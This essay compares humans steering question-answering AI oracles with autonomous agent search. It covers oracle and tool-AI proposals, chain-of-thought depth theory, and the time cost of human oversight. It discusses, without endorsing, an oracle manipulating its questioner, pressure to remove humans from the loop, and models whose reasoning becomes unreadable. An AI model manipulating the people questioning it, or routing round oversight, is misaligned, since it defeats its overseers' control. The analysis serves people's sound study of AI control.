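# Human-Guided Use of AI Oracles Compared with Autonomous Search

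## What it means to steer an AI oracle

An AI oracle is an artificial intelligence system that only answers questions. It takes no other actions, such as sending emails, running experiments or moving money. An AI agent chooses and carries out its own steps toward a goal. People who worry about losing control of very capable AI have long found oracles attractive because a person decides what to do with each answer. However, an oracle might not be useful enough, because many hard problems require a long series of steps that each depend on the one before. An agent can work through these steps by itself, but an oracle has to wait for a person after each answer.

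A person steers an AI oracle by reading each answer and deciding what to ask next, which keeps the oracle going. It is an open question whether people can steer well and fast enough to keep up with machines that continue on their own. The evidence comes from the theory of computation, chess, experiments and recent scientific work.

### A proof, one lemma at a time

Suppose a mathematician wants to prove Fermat's theorem that every prime number with a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares (for example, 13 = 4 + 9). She does not know the proof, but she has an oracle that can settle only one small claim, or lemma, per question.

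Her first idea is to subtract the largest square below the prime and hope the difference is also a square. This works for 5, 13, 17, 29 and 37. She asks whether it always works, and the oracle returns a counterexample: 41 − 36 = 5, which is not a square. She drops the idea and asks what follows from the prime leaving a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The oracle answers that for any such prime p there is a whole number x for which x² + 1 is a multiple of p. For 13, x = 5 works, since 5² + 1 = 26, which is twice 13.

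She then notices something the answer did not mention, which is that x² + 1 is already a sum of two squares, x² and 1², but equals a multiple of p instead of p itself. So she needs smaller numbers. She asks whether there are whole numbers a and b, not both zero and both smaller than √p in size, for which a − xb is a multiple of p. There are, because more than p pairs (a, b) have both numbers between 0 and √p, and a − xb can leave only p different remainders on division by p. Two of the pairs must therefore share a remainder, and subtracting one pair from the other gives the a and b she wants.

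Finally, she asks whether a² + b² must then be a multiple of p. It must, because a² leaves the same remainder as x²b² when divided by p, and x²b² + b² is a multiple of x² + 1, which is itself a multiple of p. Since a² + b² is more than 0 and less than 2p, it must equal p. For p = 13, a = −3 and b = 2 give 9 + 4 = 13.

She did the searching, which means trying possibilities, judging them, and using the results to choose what to try next. The oracle in this story did none of it. In autonomous search, a machine makes all of those choices until it stops or reports. She used four rounds. A round is one pass of the loop, in which one or more questions go out together, the answers come back, and the searcher chooses what to ask next.

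Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computing steps in which each step needs the result of the previous one. If each lemma counts as a single step, her proof has a serial depth of three, because she could not phrase the question about a and b until she had x, and she needed all of them for the last question. The failed first idea is not part of that chain, and it added a round only because she asked about it alone. If she had sent it with the question about the remainder, she would have finished in three rounds. With a thousand copies of the oracle, she could test a thousand ideas at once but would still need three rounds, unless she guessed a later question before she had the answer that suggested it.

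### Where the proposal came from

The *Oracle AI* entry on the LessWrong forum credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes a confined machine that has no manipulators and communicates with people only through text messages. It also gives a political reason to prefer an oracle. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want different values in an autonomous AI, but they could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately.

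The same paper describes a trade-off between how safe an oracle is and how informative its answers are. An oracle limited to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" would need much longer to manipulate the person asking. Richer answers raise that risk but reduce the number of follow-up questions. The person therefore has to work through more of the chain of questions when the answers are safer and less detailed.

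Holden Karnofsky based a similar design on ordinary software. He was at the charity evaluator GiveWell, looking into the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI, and in May and June 2011 he debated the matter with one of its supporters, the programmer Jaan Tallinn. In their published exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), the model is Google Maps. The user names a destination, and the program shows a route but never drives the car. If the user adds a constraint or changes the destination, the program shows another route.

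A year later, Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, called this "tool mode" and said a tool differs from an agent by a single instruction. Both calculate which action would score best on some measure, given the data they have. The tool then displays that action with its likely consequences and the alternatives, while the agent executes it. Karnofsky thought such a tool could be extraordinarily useful and far safer. He distinguished it from an oracle because the oracles he had read about were either hostile systems locked in a box or systems with a built-in goal of answering helpfully, and a tool has no goals of its own. This distinction concerns how the systems work internally, and Karnofsky's tool is still an oracle in how people use it.

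A more important difference from the mathematician's oracle is that all of the search happens inside the tool. The program sketch that Karnofsky sent to Tallinn goes through every possible action, predicts and scores the outcome of each, and reports the one that scores best. A user who rejects a route and asks again is correcting the goal, not supplying steps that the program could not take. The mathematician has a harder job because she gets pieces from her oracle and has to work out their order herself.

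One reason for a person to take on the harder job of guiding the search appears in *Superintelligence 16*, a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A participant takes Bostrom to be arguing that a strong enough search process is more or less a goal, so a tool that searches hard enough would be dangerous in much the same ways as an agent. If that is right, restricting a system to giving answers removes only part of the danger, and some of the rest goes away only when a person does the searching instead of the machine.

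Tallinn doubted that the arrangement would last. He wrote that it would be trivial to connect a "master" program that queried the oracle repeatedly in pursuit of a measurable goal, which would create a powerful optimizer. He also expected groups with rival systems to be under enormous pressure to cut their systems' idle time, including time spent waiting for the next human interaction. Karnofsky agreed about the pressure but thought it hardly mattered, because whoever first switched on such a system could probably use its answers to get decisively ahead. In the phone call that preceded their emails, he had said that he expected a human-computer team to surpass human ability in any given domain before a computer did so on its own. That may well be true, but it leaves open how long the team would stay ahead once a computer could surpass human ability alone.

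By 2012 Karnofsky was answering the objection that people would build agents anyway, to outrace other teams. He replied that this called for security measures to stop them, but did not argue that tools would win the race. *Superintelligence 15*, another session of the reading group, framed the worry in terms of how often a person has to step in. Checking in with an AI once a day might add very little delay, even if it did an unimaginable number of tasks in between, but having to understand every decision it made about its own internal resources could make everything very slow. Such delays might be minor compared with a catastrophe and still be too long for supervised systems to compete. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* went further, arguing that agents will beat tools on intelligence as well as on economics.

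### Quality, time and cost

The dispute here is over competitiveness, meaning how close a safer way of using AI comes to the best alternative in quality, speed and cost. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) divides the idea slightly differently, into performance, cost and date. A system is date-competitive if people can create it about as soon as its rivals. In a very fast race, a project whose system is twice as capable and half the price but takes 100 days longer to build will lose. Date matters little for steering, since anyone who has the model inside an agent can also question it directly. Speed matters a great deal. Kokotajlo counts it as part of performance, but steering requires treating it separately from quality, because a person in the loop may well improve quality while drastically reducing speed.

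That leaves three things to measure: quality, elapsed time and cost. In the example, quality is whether the mathematician ends up with a correct proof, and how strong the theorem is. Elapsed time runs from her first question to the last answer, including the time she spends reading, thinking and sleeping. Cost is the computing bill plus her salary. A method can easily do well on one measure and badly on another. If the mathematician chooses her questions well, she may need four rounds where a program needs four thousand, and steering then costs little in computing but a lot in wages.

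How much each one matters depends on the problem. Another week's delay makes little difference to a theorem that has been open for decades, but a one-second delay can wipe out a trading program's whole advantage. The kind of rivalry matters too. Kokotajlo suggests that in a long strategic contest between great powers, having the most capable AI advisers would matter much more than having cheap ones.

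### The argument in four premises

The case that a person with an oracle can rival autonomous search on deep problems runs as follows.

1. Some valuable questions need long chains of dependent steps.
2. One answer from the oracle supplies only a limited number of those steps.
3. A person can supply the rest by turning answers into new questions.
4. The person can do this well and quickly enough to rival a system that loops by itself.

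Premise 1 is plausible, but it is only assumed here for the sake of the test. If it is false, the case for oracles is stronger, because valuable questions would be shallow or would split into independent pieces that a person could send out together in one round. An oracle would then need few follow-ups, and a loop would add little. The case for agents would have to rest on something other than depth, such as saving people the trouble of carrying out the answers.

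If premise 2 is false, the person asks once and gets everything. This makes the oracle more useful, but it also means that the oracle does the search itself while producing the answer. Steering then adds nothing, and the oracle has whatever dangers a strong search brings.

Premise 3 concerns what is possible given unlimited patience. The proof above supports it slightly, but also shows how it could fail. The proof depended on the mathematician seeing that x² + 1 was already a sum of two squares. If the lemmas had been ones she could not understand, she might not have noticed anything similar, and her next question would have been little better than a guess.

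Premise 4 compares steering with autonomous search, so it can fail even when premise 3 holds. If a person takes a year to steer an oracle to the right answer and a program gets there in a weekend, steering can reach the depth but is much slower. Premise 4 can also hold for a reason unrelated to the person's speed, if the program loops quickly but chooses its questions badly.

### Approving, delegating and steering

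People stay involved in the work of AI systems in other ways that are easy to confuse with steering. *Superintelligence 15* summarises the terms Bostrom's book uses for some of these systems. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue objectives that may be long-range. Either could come with a preview, a description of what it is about to do.

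A preview lets a person approve or refuse a step before the AI takes it. If the mathematician worked this way, the machine would tell her that it planned to try a counting argument next, and she would say yes or no. She could block a bad step, but every idea about what to try would come from the machine. How well she could judge a step would also depend on how well the machine described it. According to the reading-group notes, a preview helps when the AI already knows which features of a plan might bother the person, but does little when the AI is wrong about the person's values and doesn't know how.

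Setting a goal and checking the result takes still less of her time. She states the theorem, goes away, and comes back to a proof that she or a proof-checking program can verify. She acts only twice, however many steps the search takes. When she steers, her work grows with every round, but she decides every change of direction. "Human in the loop" may mean any of these arrangements, and results about one do not carry over to the others without further argument.

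Present AI systems also blur the distinction between oracles and autonomous search, because they do some of the search themselves. A current language model can return a whole proof of the two-squares theorem in one answer. Such models can reason at length before they reply, trying routes and abandoning them, and people can also run them as agents. The oracle that does no search of its own is therefore a limiting case, useful because it shows what a person contributes when she has to direct the whole search. With a real model she steers less often, since one answer may cover fifty lemmas, but she still has to decide what to ask next.

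## How a chain of questions adds up to a deep computation

How much one answer can cover depends on how a language model produces it. Most current models are transformers, neural networks that take in a text and predict its next token, which is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model passes numbers that represent the text once through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer does thousands of calculations in parallel but needs the results of the layer below it. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps the model can take before it produces a token.

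In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated this limit for Gemma 3, a family of models from Google. They measured the longest chain of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, between one readable token and the next. With the longest text each model accepts, the chain has at most 4,490 operations in the smallest model and 11,662 in the largest. Doubling the length of the text gives the model more operations to do in parallel but adds only 20 to the largest model's figure, because adding up twice as many numbers in pairs takes just one more stage.

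Several thousand operations are plenty for a small problem, but may not be enough if the problem grows and the network stays the same. For example, suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a long written list describes swaps between cups. A person can find the ball by following the list one swap at a time. A model that has to name the final cup in its first token doesn't have enough layers to do that. It could instead combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which would take ten stages for a thousand swaps. But a million swaps would take twenty stages, and a long enough list would need more stages than the model's fixed number of layers allows.

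*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) explains that transformers that answer at once can solve only problems in a class called TC<sup>0</sup>, which circuits of some fixed depth can solve without becoming impractically wide. If some widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are true, following the ball and working out what a list of if-then rules implies are both outside that class. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) places essentially all known results about transformers without written steps within the same class.

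### Writing the steps down

The limit applies to one token at a time. Each token the model writes goes back into the first layer with the rest of the text, and the next pass can build on it. A model that writes down where the ball is after each swap needs only a shallow calculation per swap. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought.

How much a chain of thought helps depends on its length. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length (about 20 steps for a million tokens), the gain is slight at best. If the number of steps is proportional to the input's length, a transformer can follow the ball. If it can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that computer scientists usually treat as solvable in a reasonable time. In the proof, each written token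 stands for one step of a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer.

The transformer in that proof is idealised too. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) obtained a similar result in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* for networks that round their numbers coarsely, which makes them much closer to real ones. These networks still have to grow as the text gets longer, though only slowly. Brösamle and Eckstein also warn that a network may be able to represent a calculation that training never teaches it.

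The second premise of the case for steering was that one answer supplies only a limited number of the steps a deep problem needs. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) supports this premise by proving that even a small increase in the number of reasoning steps lets transformers solve problems they could not solve before. More steps therefore remain useful however long the answer already is. However, the theorem concerns problems of growing size, and one answer may well provide enough steps for a particular question.

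Experiments fit the theory fairly well. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), writing out steps helped only on tasks that computer scientists believe parallel computation cannot speed up much. It did not help on tasks that a model could do in a single pass. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) cite tests on four sets of mathematics problems, where one long chain of reasoning consistently beat a majority vote over several shorter chains that used the same total number of tokens.

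### A person as part of the circuit

When a model's output goes back in as input, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the whole process as one large circuit, with the output wires of one copy of the network connected to the input wires of the next. The circuit is the same length whether the program that runs the model passes the text along or a person copies an answer and pastes it into her next question.

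This gives a simple formula for how deep a steered computation can go. If each answer has a serial depth of at most d, and each of n rounds uses the answer from the round before, the longest chain of steps has a length of at most

d + d + … + d = n × d.

A 1,000-token answer from the largest Gemma 3 model can contain a chain of up to 11.7 million operations. Twenty rounds of such answers can contain a chain of 233 million, plus whatever the person works out in between. Questions asked in the same round add only one answer to the chain, since none can use another's answer. Twenty unrelated questions are only as deep as their deepest answer, even if the person asks them on different days.

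The third premise, that a person can supply the missing steps, is therefore true in a narrow sense. Merrill and Sabharwal's result implies that someone with unlimited patience who copies text accurately could lead a suitable oracle through any calculation in P without understanding any of it, even if each answer were a single token long.

### Twenty rounds, two rounds or a thousand

The formula doesn't specify how many rounds a problem needs. Suppose someone wants to find a name in an alphabetical list of a million names, and her oracle can only answer whether the name comes after a given position. If she asks one question per round, she can ask about the middle of the list, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on. This takes 20 rounds, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

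With 999 questions a round, she needs only two rounds. The first divides the list into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 names, and the answers together identify one block. The second divides that block into single names. In general, asking q questions at once divides the number of remaining names by q + 1.

| Questions per round | Rounds | Questions in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 9 | 6 | 54 |
| 99 | 3 | 297 |
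| 999 | 2 | 1,998 |
| 999,999 | 1 | 999,999 |

The first few questions added to each round save the most rounds. Going from one question a round to nine saves 14 rounds for 34 more questions in total, while going from 99 to 999 saves one round for 1,701 more. If oracle answers are plentiful and the person's time is scarce, she should still send the larger batch.

Now suppose she wants to apply a hash function 1,000 times, starting with a word and then hashing each result. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters that looks random, and the slightest change in the text changes the whole string. If the oracle can compute one hash per answer, she needs 1,000 rounds. A million copies of the oracle would not reduce that number, because nobody can ask for the 500th hash without the 499th, and the chance of guessing a string of 64 random-looking characters is practically zero.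 (Cryptographers have found no shortcut for the usual hash functions, but no one has proved that none exists.) She can save rounds only by getting more depth from each answer. If one answer covered 50 hashes, she would need only 20 rounds.

Checking the chain is much faster than producing it. If somebody gives her all 1,000 results, she can ask 1,000 questions at once, one for each result, to check whether it is the hash of the one before, and find every mistake in a single round. She can check a proof the same way if it is written out in small steps. So a group of people with many copies of an oracle could quickly check a very deep piece of work, even if none of them could have produced it quickly.

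### Which kind real problems resemble

Liu and colleagues think many important problems resemble the hash chain. They call a problem inherently serial if no circuit can solve it in far fewer steps than the problem's size without becoming enormously wide, and they argue that predicting the motion of many colliding bodies is one such problem. Where a billiard ball goes after its 50th collision depends on the 49th. Instead of working through the collisions in order, one could guess a whole sequence and check all its steps at once, but the number of possible guesses grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. They also classify long-range planning and answering mathematical questions as inherently serial.

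There are several reasons to be careful with this list. It rests on the unproved belief that some problems in P do not parallelise. Liu and colleagues also point out that their claims concern the worst case, so a parallel method might handle most of the cases people meet, or give a good enough approximate answer. The label describes how depth grows with the size of a problem, so we can infer little from it about how deep any one problem is. For example, Liu and colleagues count even grade-school word problems as inherently serial in general, but a child solves a typical one in a handful of steps.

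A problem can also look serial because the usual methods for solving it are serial. One example is deciding whether n workers can each have a different job when each worker is qualified for only some of the n jobs. *Bipartite Perfect Matching in Deterministic NC* (Limaye and Husfeldt, 2026) explains that the textbook algorithms start with a partial assignment and repeatedly reshuffle it to fit in one more worker. The paper calls this process inherently sequential, because each reshuffle depends on all the earlier ones. With 1,000 workers, a person who asked an oracle for one reshuffle at a time could need 1,000 rounds.

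Another method avoids the chain. It uses a table with a row for each worker and a column for each job, with a random number wherever the worker is qualified for the job and zeros everywhere else. The table's determinant is a single number, calculated by adding and subtracting one term for each possible full assignment. If the determinant isn't zero, a full assignment exists. If it is zero, there is almost certainly none, though the terms may occasionally cancel by chance. Computers can calculate determinants in parallel in very few stages. In June 2026, *Bipartite Matching is in NC* (Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for random numbers. A person who knew about determinants could avoid nearly all of the thousand rounds, which more diligent copying in the first method could not do.

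Most research involves search with backtracking, which differs from both the list of names and the hash chain. The researcher tries something, runs into trouble, and goes back to an earlier choice. For example, a puzzle with 30 yes-or-no choices has about 1.07 billion combinations. In principle, a person could send them all out in one round. Working through the choices in order takes more rounds but lets her learn from failure. If one dead end shows that the third and seventh choices cannot both be "yes", she can rule out a quarter of all the combinations, including hundreds of millions she has never checked. A thousand copies of the oracle working on separate parts of the puzzle would miss this unless they stopped to share their results.

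The best practical programs for logic puzzles of this kind use CDCL (conflict-driven clause learning), which records the cause of each dead end and uses it to rule out others. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that is faster in theory than almost anyone had thought possible for such problems. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow nevertheless predicts, on the blog page *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book* (2026), that no version of it will ever beat CDCL in practice. Search with backtracking thus lies between the two examples. Asking more questions in each round saves rounds, but the savings shrink quickly because the most useful next question often depends on why the last idea failed.

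### What the person adds

A scaffold, which is an ordinary program that calls a model repeatedly and feeds its outputs back to it, can copy each answer into the next question as well as a person can, and it reaches the same depth, n × d. The person's contribution must therefore come from her decisions about which question to ask, which ideas to drop, when to go back, and which answers to distrust.

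Such decisions can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, with ten plausible ideas at each step and only one right sequence. Trying every sequence would take 10 billion attempts. If the person can see that half of the ideas at each step are hopeless, fewer than 10 million sequences remain. If she can tell from each answer whether she is still on the right sequence, she needs at most 100 questions, which she can send in ten rounds of ten.

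Her mistakes also compound. If she has a 5% chance of throwing out the right idea at each of ten steps, she loses the solution in about 40% of cases, and then she can't find it by asking more questions unless she goes back. A blind search would eventually find it.

Errors in the answers add up in a similar way. If each answer is right 98% of the time and a proof needs 50 right answers in a row, the whole chain is right only 36% of the time. If a person notices half of the wrong answers and gets right ones when she asks again, that rises to about 61%. If she notices nine out of ten, it rises to about 90%. The last two figures are optimistic, because a model that gets something wrong once may well get it wrong again, and she is most likely to miss the mistakes that look most plausible.

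None of these figures depends on the judge being human. The scaffold can ask the oracle itself which of ten ideas looks best, or whether the last answer contains a mistake. A person improves on this automated loop only to the extent that her judgement is better than the model's, or at least that she makes different mistakes. In the determinant example, she helps if she thinks of determinants and the model doesn't. This condition is far stronger than the third premise requires, but it is the one that matters for the fourth, which compares steering with autonomous search.

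### What gets lost between rounds

She can also judge only what the oracle writes down. Anything else it computed is lost when the answer ends, and if she starts a new conversation, the oracle has only what she puts in the question.

Brösamle and Eckstein also studied models that periodically write a summary and continue from it alone. They proved that such a model can carry out a very long computation if the summary has room for everything needed to continue. Sometimes a short summary is enough, as in the hash chain, where it needs to contain only the latest string and the number of hashes left, however many steps have been completed.

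They also trained small models to solve Sudoku puzzles by a standard search, in which the solver fills in a cell, continues, and backs up after a contradiction. Models that wrote summaries reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size that wrote one unbroken chain failed once the text grew past a certain length. Discarding most of the earlier text helped because the search needs only the current grid and a record of its open guesses, which fit in a short summary.

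A half-finished program or a proof with several failed approaches is harder to summarise. Relay programming, an experiment that the research organisation Ought ran from September to November 2018 and lists on its *Factored Cognition* page, gives some idea of the difficulty. Ought wanted to know whether people could solve hard problems by splitting them into small, self-contained parts. This question also matters for iterated amplification, a proposal for building capable AI out of many small pieces of human-like work.

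The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. The first player had ten minutes to read the problem, make notes in a shared document and start on the code. A new player who had seen neither the problem nor the earlier work then took over for ten minutes, and so on until someone computed the right answer. Ought expected a player working alone to need 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

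The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total, and solved four. Only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people. In the longest chain, 41 players spent almost seven hours in total on one problem without solving it. They made good progress, but a mistake in one line of the code remained through to the last player. On another problem, the players' answer was off by only about one part in a hundred million.

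One player sometimes opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and spent the whole ten minutes reading. The same player got furthest when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Some players spent their turns tidying the notes for the next person, and others began to label their notes so that later players would know what to skip.

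Four out of 40 is a poor result, but it is weak evidence about how much a relay loses. The average problem got only about seven turns, or 72 minutes, so many chains may have stopped too early. The players had little practice, and Ought did not run a proper comparison with people working alone. Better note-taking might have improved the result a lot.

Steering is also easier than the relay because the same person stays from beginning to end. She remembers why she gave up on an idea three days ago, even if no document mentions it. The oracle comes fresh to each question, like a relay player, but it can read ten pages in seconds. She can even paste in the whole history without reading it, which preserves the state of the computation perfectly. However, her own choices are only as good as her grasp of that history, and having it in front of her doesn't guarantee that she understands it. The mistake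 that survived 41 relay players was in plain view the whole time. In a long project, the limit is likely to be how much of the history she understands, since she can always copy the rest.

### Search inside one answer

Companies have meanwhile moved much of this loop into the model. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to try out and abandon ideas in a long chain of thought before it replies. It usually learns this through training that rewards correct final answers. The Sudoku models also tried out and abandoned ideas, on a smaller scale. Steps that once required a person's follow-up questions now happen in the model's own text.

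In the depth formula, this makes d larger and n smaller. If a model with the depth of the largest Gemma 3 writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, a single answer can contain a chain of about 117 million operations, the same number as in ten rounds of 1,000-token answers. Putting the model in a scaffold lets the process run for much longer. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, Anthropic's model Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days in 2026 to produce a computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A person supplying every step of such a project would have had to handle millions of lines.

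For many questions the second premise is now false in practice, and the person has nothing left to steer. For harder questions she still chooses what to ask next, but longer answers give her fewer chances to catch a mistake early. If she asks for one lemma at a time, she can catch a false third lemma before anything depends on it, but if she gets 50 lemmas in one answer, the 47 after it may already depend on it. The model might go back and correct the mistake itself, in which case she has lost nothing. If it doesn't, she has to find one bad step in a long argument that she did not choose and may not follow.

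The reasoning at least passes through readable text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measured the chain of operations between tokens because a model that can do only limited work between one token and the next has to put long reasoning where people can see it. They expect the text to stay fairly readable as long as most of a model's training consists of imitating human writing, and to become less readable if training for correct answers comes to dominate. Some researchers have proposed models that feed their internal numbers back into themselves without turning them into words. A person could still choose the next question for such a model, but she would have only its final answer to base that choice on.

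## What each human decision costs in time and attention

A chain of questions can go equally deep whether a person or a program carries each answer into the next question, but it takes longer with a person. If the model needs a time m to produce each answer, and the person needs a time h before she sends the next question, a chain of n rounds takes

T = n × (m + h).

In this formula, h is human latency, the time between an answer being ready and the next question going out. A scaffold that runs the same chain without the human takes about n × m, plus the time the model spends choosing the questions.

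If the model answers in 5 seconds and the person needs 60 to decide, a thousand rounds take 65,000 seconds, or about 18 hours. At eight hours a day, she finishes on the third day. Without a person, the scaffold finishes the same number of rounds in 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes.

### Where the minute goes

Sixty seconds is a short time for a person to notice that the answer has arrived, read it, judge whether it is right, decide what to ask next, and type the question.

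Reading time is the easiest part of a decision to measure. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute and fiction at 260. According to Education Progress, most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words per minute.

Models write much faster than people read. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* lists output speeds of 66 tokens per second for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 75 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so Claude Fable 5.1 writes about 250 words in 5 seconds. An average reader needs 62 seconds to read them, so in the example above, reading alone would take up the whole minute.

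The person guiding the model doesn't have to read every word it produces. A reasoning model may work for several minutes and then give her a hundred words. She can start reading while the model is still writing, but this saves at most the few seconds that the writing takes. Code is slower to read than prose. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study of programmers who run several AI coding agents at once, cites figures of 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code per minute for an agent and 20 to 40 for a person reading with full concentration. At those rates, an agent writes a 400-line program in two or three minutes, and she needs 10 to 20 minutes to read it.

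Typing takes less time, but not a negligible amount. A Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers, reported in The New York Times (2024), found an average typing speed of 51 words per minute. At that speed, a 20-word question takes about 24 seconds to type. Dictating it at 160 words per minute, a comfortable speed for a spoken presentation, would take less than 8 seconds. Reading even a short answer of 150 words and typing a 20-word reply takes about a minute, not including time to think.

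### How fast a person can decide

Nobody has a similar average for judging an answer or choosing the next question, because both depend so much on the problem. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, which is the nearest thing to a general speed limit. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

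An expert typist copies a manuscript at 120 words per minute, or 10 characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist handles about 10 bits per second. The rate is similar in tasks that need little finger movement. There are about 2⁶⁵ ways to scramble a Rubik's cube, and a champion blindfolded solver memorises a scramble in about 5.5 seconds, which comes to 11.8 bits per second. In laboratory tests where people respond to one of several signals, the rate is about 5 bits per second.

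Choosing one of a thousand equally plausible questions takes about 10 bits, so a person working at the rate of these tasks would need one or two seconds. That is the least time the decision can take, and a difficult one may take much longer, because the typist and the cube solver already know how to work out the right response, whereas someone steering a hard problem usually doesn't. The mathematician proving the two-squares theorem could have told her oracle in a few seconds that x² + 1 is already a sum of two squares, but she might have needed an hour to notice it.

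The figure of 10 bits per second is also only a rough average. Zheng and Meister's table lists 28 to 45 for reading English, 39 for speech and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, objected in The New York Times that they had left out the unconscious signals that keep people standing and walking, and that including these would make the rate vastly higher. However, he accepted the argument for conscious tasks and memories, and steering is a conscious task.

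Zheng and Meister also answer the objection that we seem to take in a rich, detailed scene at every glance. They argue that much of this detail is an illusion. People see sharply only near the centre of their gaze, and feel that the rest is sharp because they can look at any part of it when they want to. What the measure counts also matters. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, explains that pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder doesn't.

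Better equipment is therefore unlikely to remove much of human latency. Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that someone using a brain implant with a huge number of channels might eventually communicate about as well as someone on the telephone. An implant could save the person most of her 24 seconds of typing, but she would still need time to understand the answer.

All this assumes that she is watching when the answer arrives. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers at Microsoft who regularly ran several coding agents in parallel, mostly because they did not want to sit and wait for one. The developers watched for a spinning icon to stop or clicked from window to window, and sometimes found that an agent had been waiting for them to answer a question they had not seen. They most often missed requests for clarification and error messages, although these needed an immediate response.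 If somebody comes back from another task after ten minutes, the delay before they notice the answer is longer than the rest of the round.

### How much time removing the person saves

The effect of a one-minute human delay depends on how long the model works between interruptions. In the table, the person always takes 60 seconds to respond, while the model's working time varies.

| Model time per round | Total time per round | Person's share of the time | Speed-up from removing her |
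|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 65 seconds | 92% | 13 times |
| 45 seconds | 105 seconds | 57% | 2.3 times |
| 5 minutes | 6 minutes | 17% | 1.2 times |
| 45 minutes | 46 minutes | 2% | 1.02 times |

Removing the person more than doubles the chain's speed if each turn takes 45 seconds, but makes the chain only about 2% faster if each turn takes 45 minutes.

These figures are examples of Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to explain why adding processors speeds up a program only so far. If a part of the job takes a share p of the total time, and someone makes that part s times as fast, the whole job becomes

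1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Removing the part entirely gives a speed-up of 1/(1 − p), and no improvement to that part alone can do better. In steering, p is the person's share of each round, h/(m + h), so removing her makes the chain 1 + h/m times as fast.

The law also limits how much a faster model speeds up work that a person keeps steering. At 66 tokens per second, a 3,000-token answer takes about 45 seconds. In June 2026 the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi announced a trillion-parameter model that produces over 1,000 tokens per second (*MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed*, 2026). At that speed, the same answer takes about 3 seconds. A scaffold would run 15 times as fast, but if a person needs 60 seconds per round, each round would drop from 105 seconds to 63, only 1.7 times as fast. Removing the person would then speed up the chain 21 times, compared with 2.3 times with the slower model.

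AI companies have good reason to keep making their models faster. Journal du Net's *IA : OpenAI, Google et Anthropic déplacent la bataille sur la vitesse* explains that each of an agent's calls to its model has to finish before the next can start, so the delays add up. In February 2026 Anthropic introduced a fast mode that produces 2.5 times as many tokens per second for a higher price, and OpenAI followed in March with one that is 1.5 times as fast. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives the normal speed of Anthropic's later Claude Opus 5 as 52.8 tokens per second, so a similar fast mode would take it to about 130. As models get faster, an agent loses more working time, relative to the length of its task, for each minute it waits for a person.

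Longer answers have the opposite effect. If the thousand 5-second steps from the first example came in answers of 50 steps each, the person would have only 20 rounds. Her total latency would fall from almost 17 hours to 20 minutes, and the whole chain would take 103 minutes, compared with 83 for the scaffold. But the answers would contain about 250,000 words, which would take her more than 17 hours to read, so she would save the time only if she left most of the text unread.

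Sending questions in batches doesn't reduce her reading time either. If each of the 100 answers in the earlier ten-step problem has 150 words, she needs about an hour to read them all, whether they arrive together or one at a time. Batching does reduce the time she spends waiting for the model, which helps a lot when the model is slow but very little when it is fast.

### Nights, weekends and laboratory work

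The last row of the table understates the person's delay because it assumes she can reply at any hour. A scaffold that runs day and night finishes a chain of 100 turns, each lasting 45 minutes, in 75 hours, or slightly more than three days. Someone who works eight hours a day and replies within a minute can send 11 questions a day, the last of which the model answers after she has gone home. She finishes on the morning of the tenth day, even if she works through the weekend. Her latency averages about 85 minutes per round, although she never spends more than a minute on a reply. Two colleagues in other time zones could eliminate most of the delay, but each of them would have to understand what the others had done.

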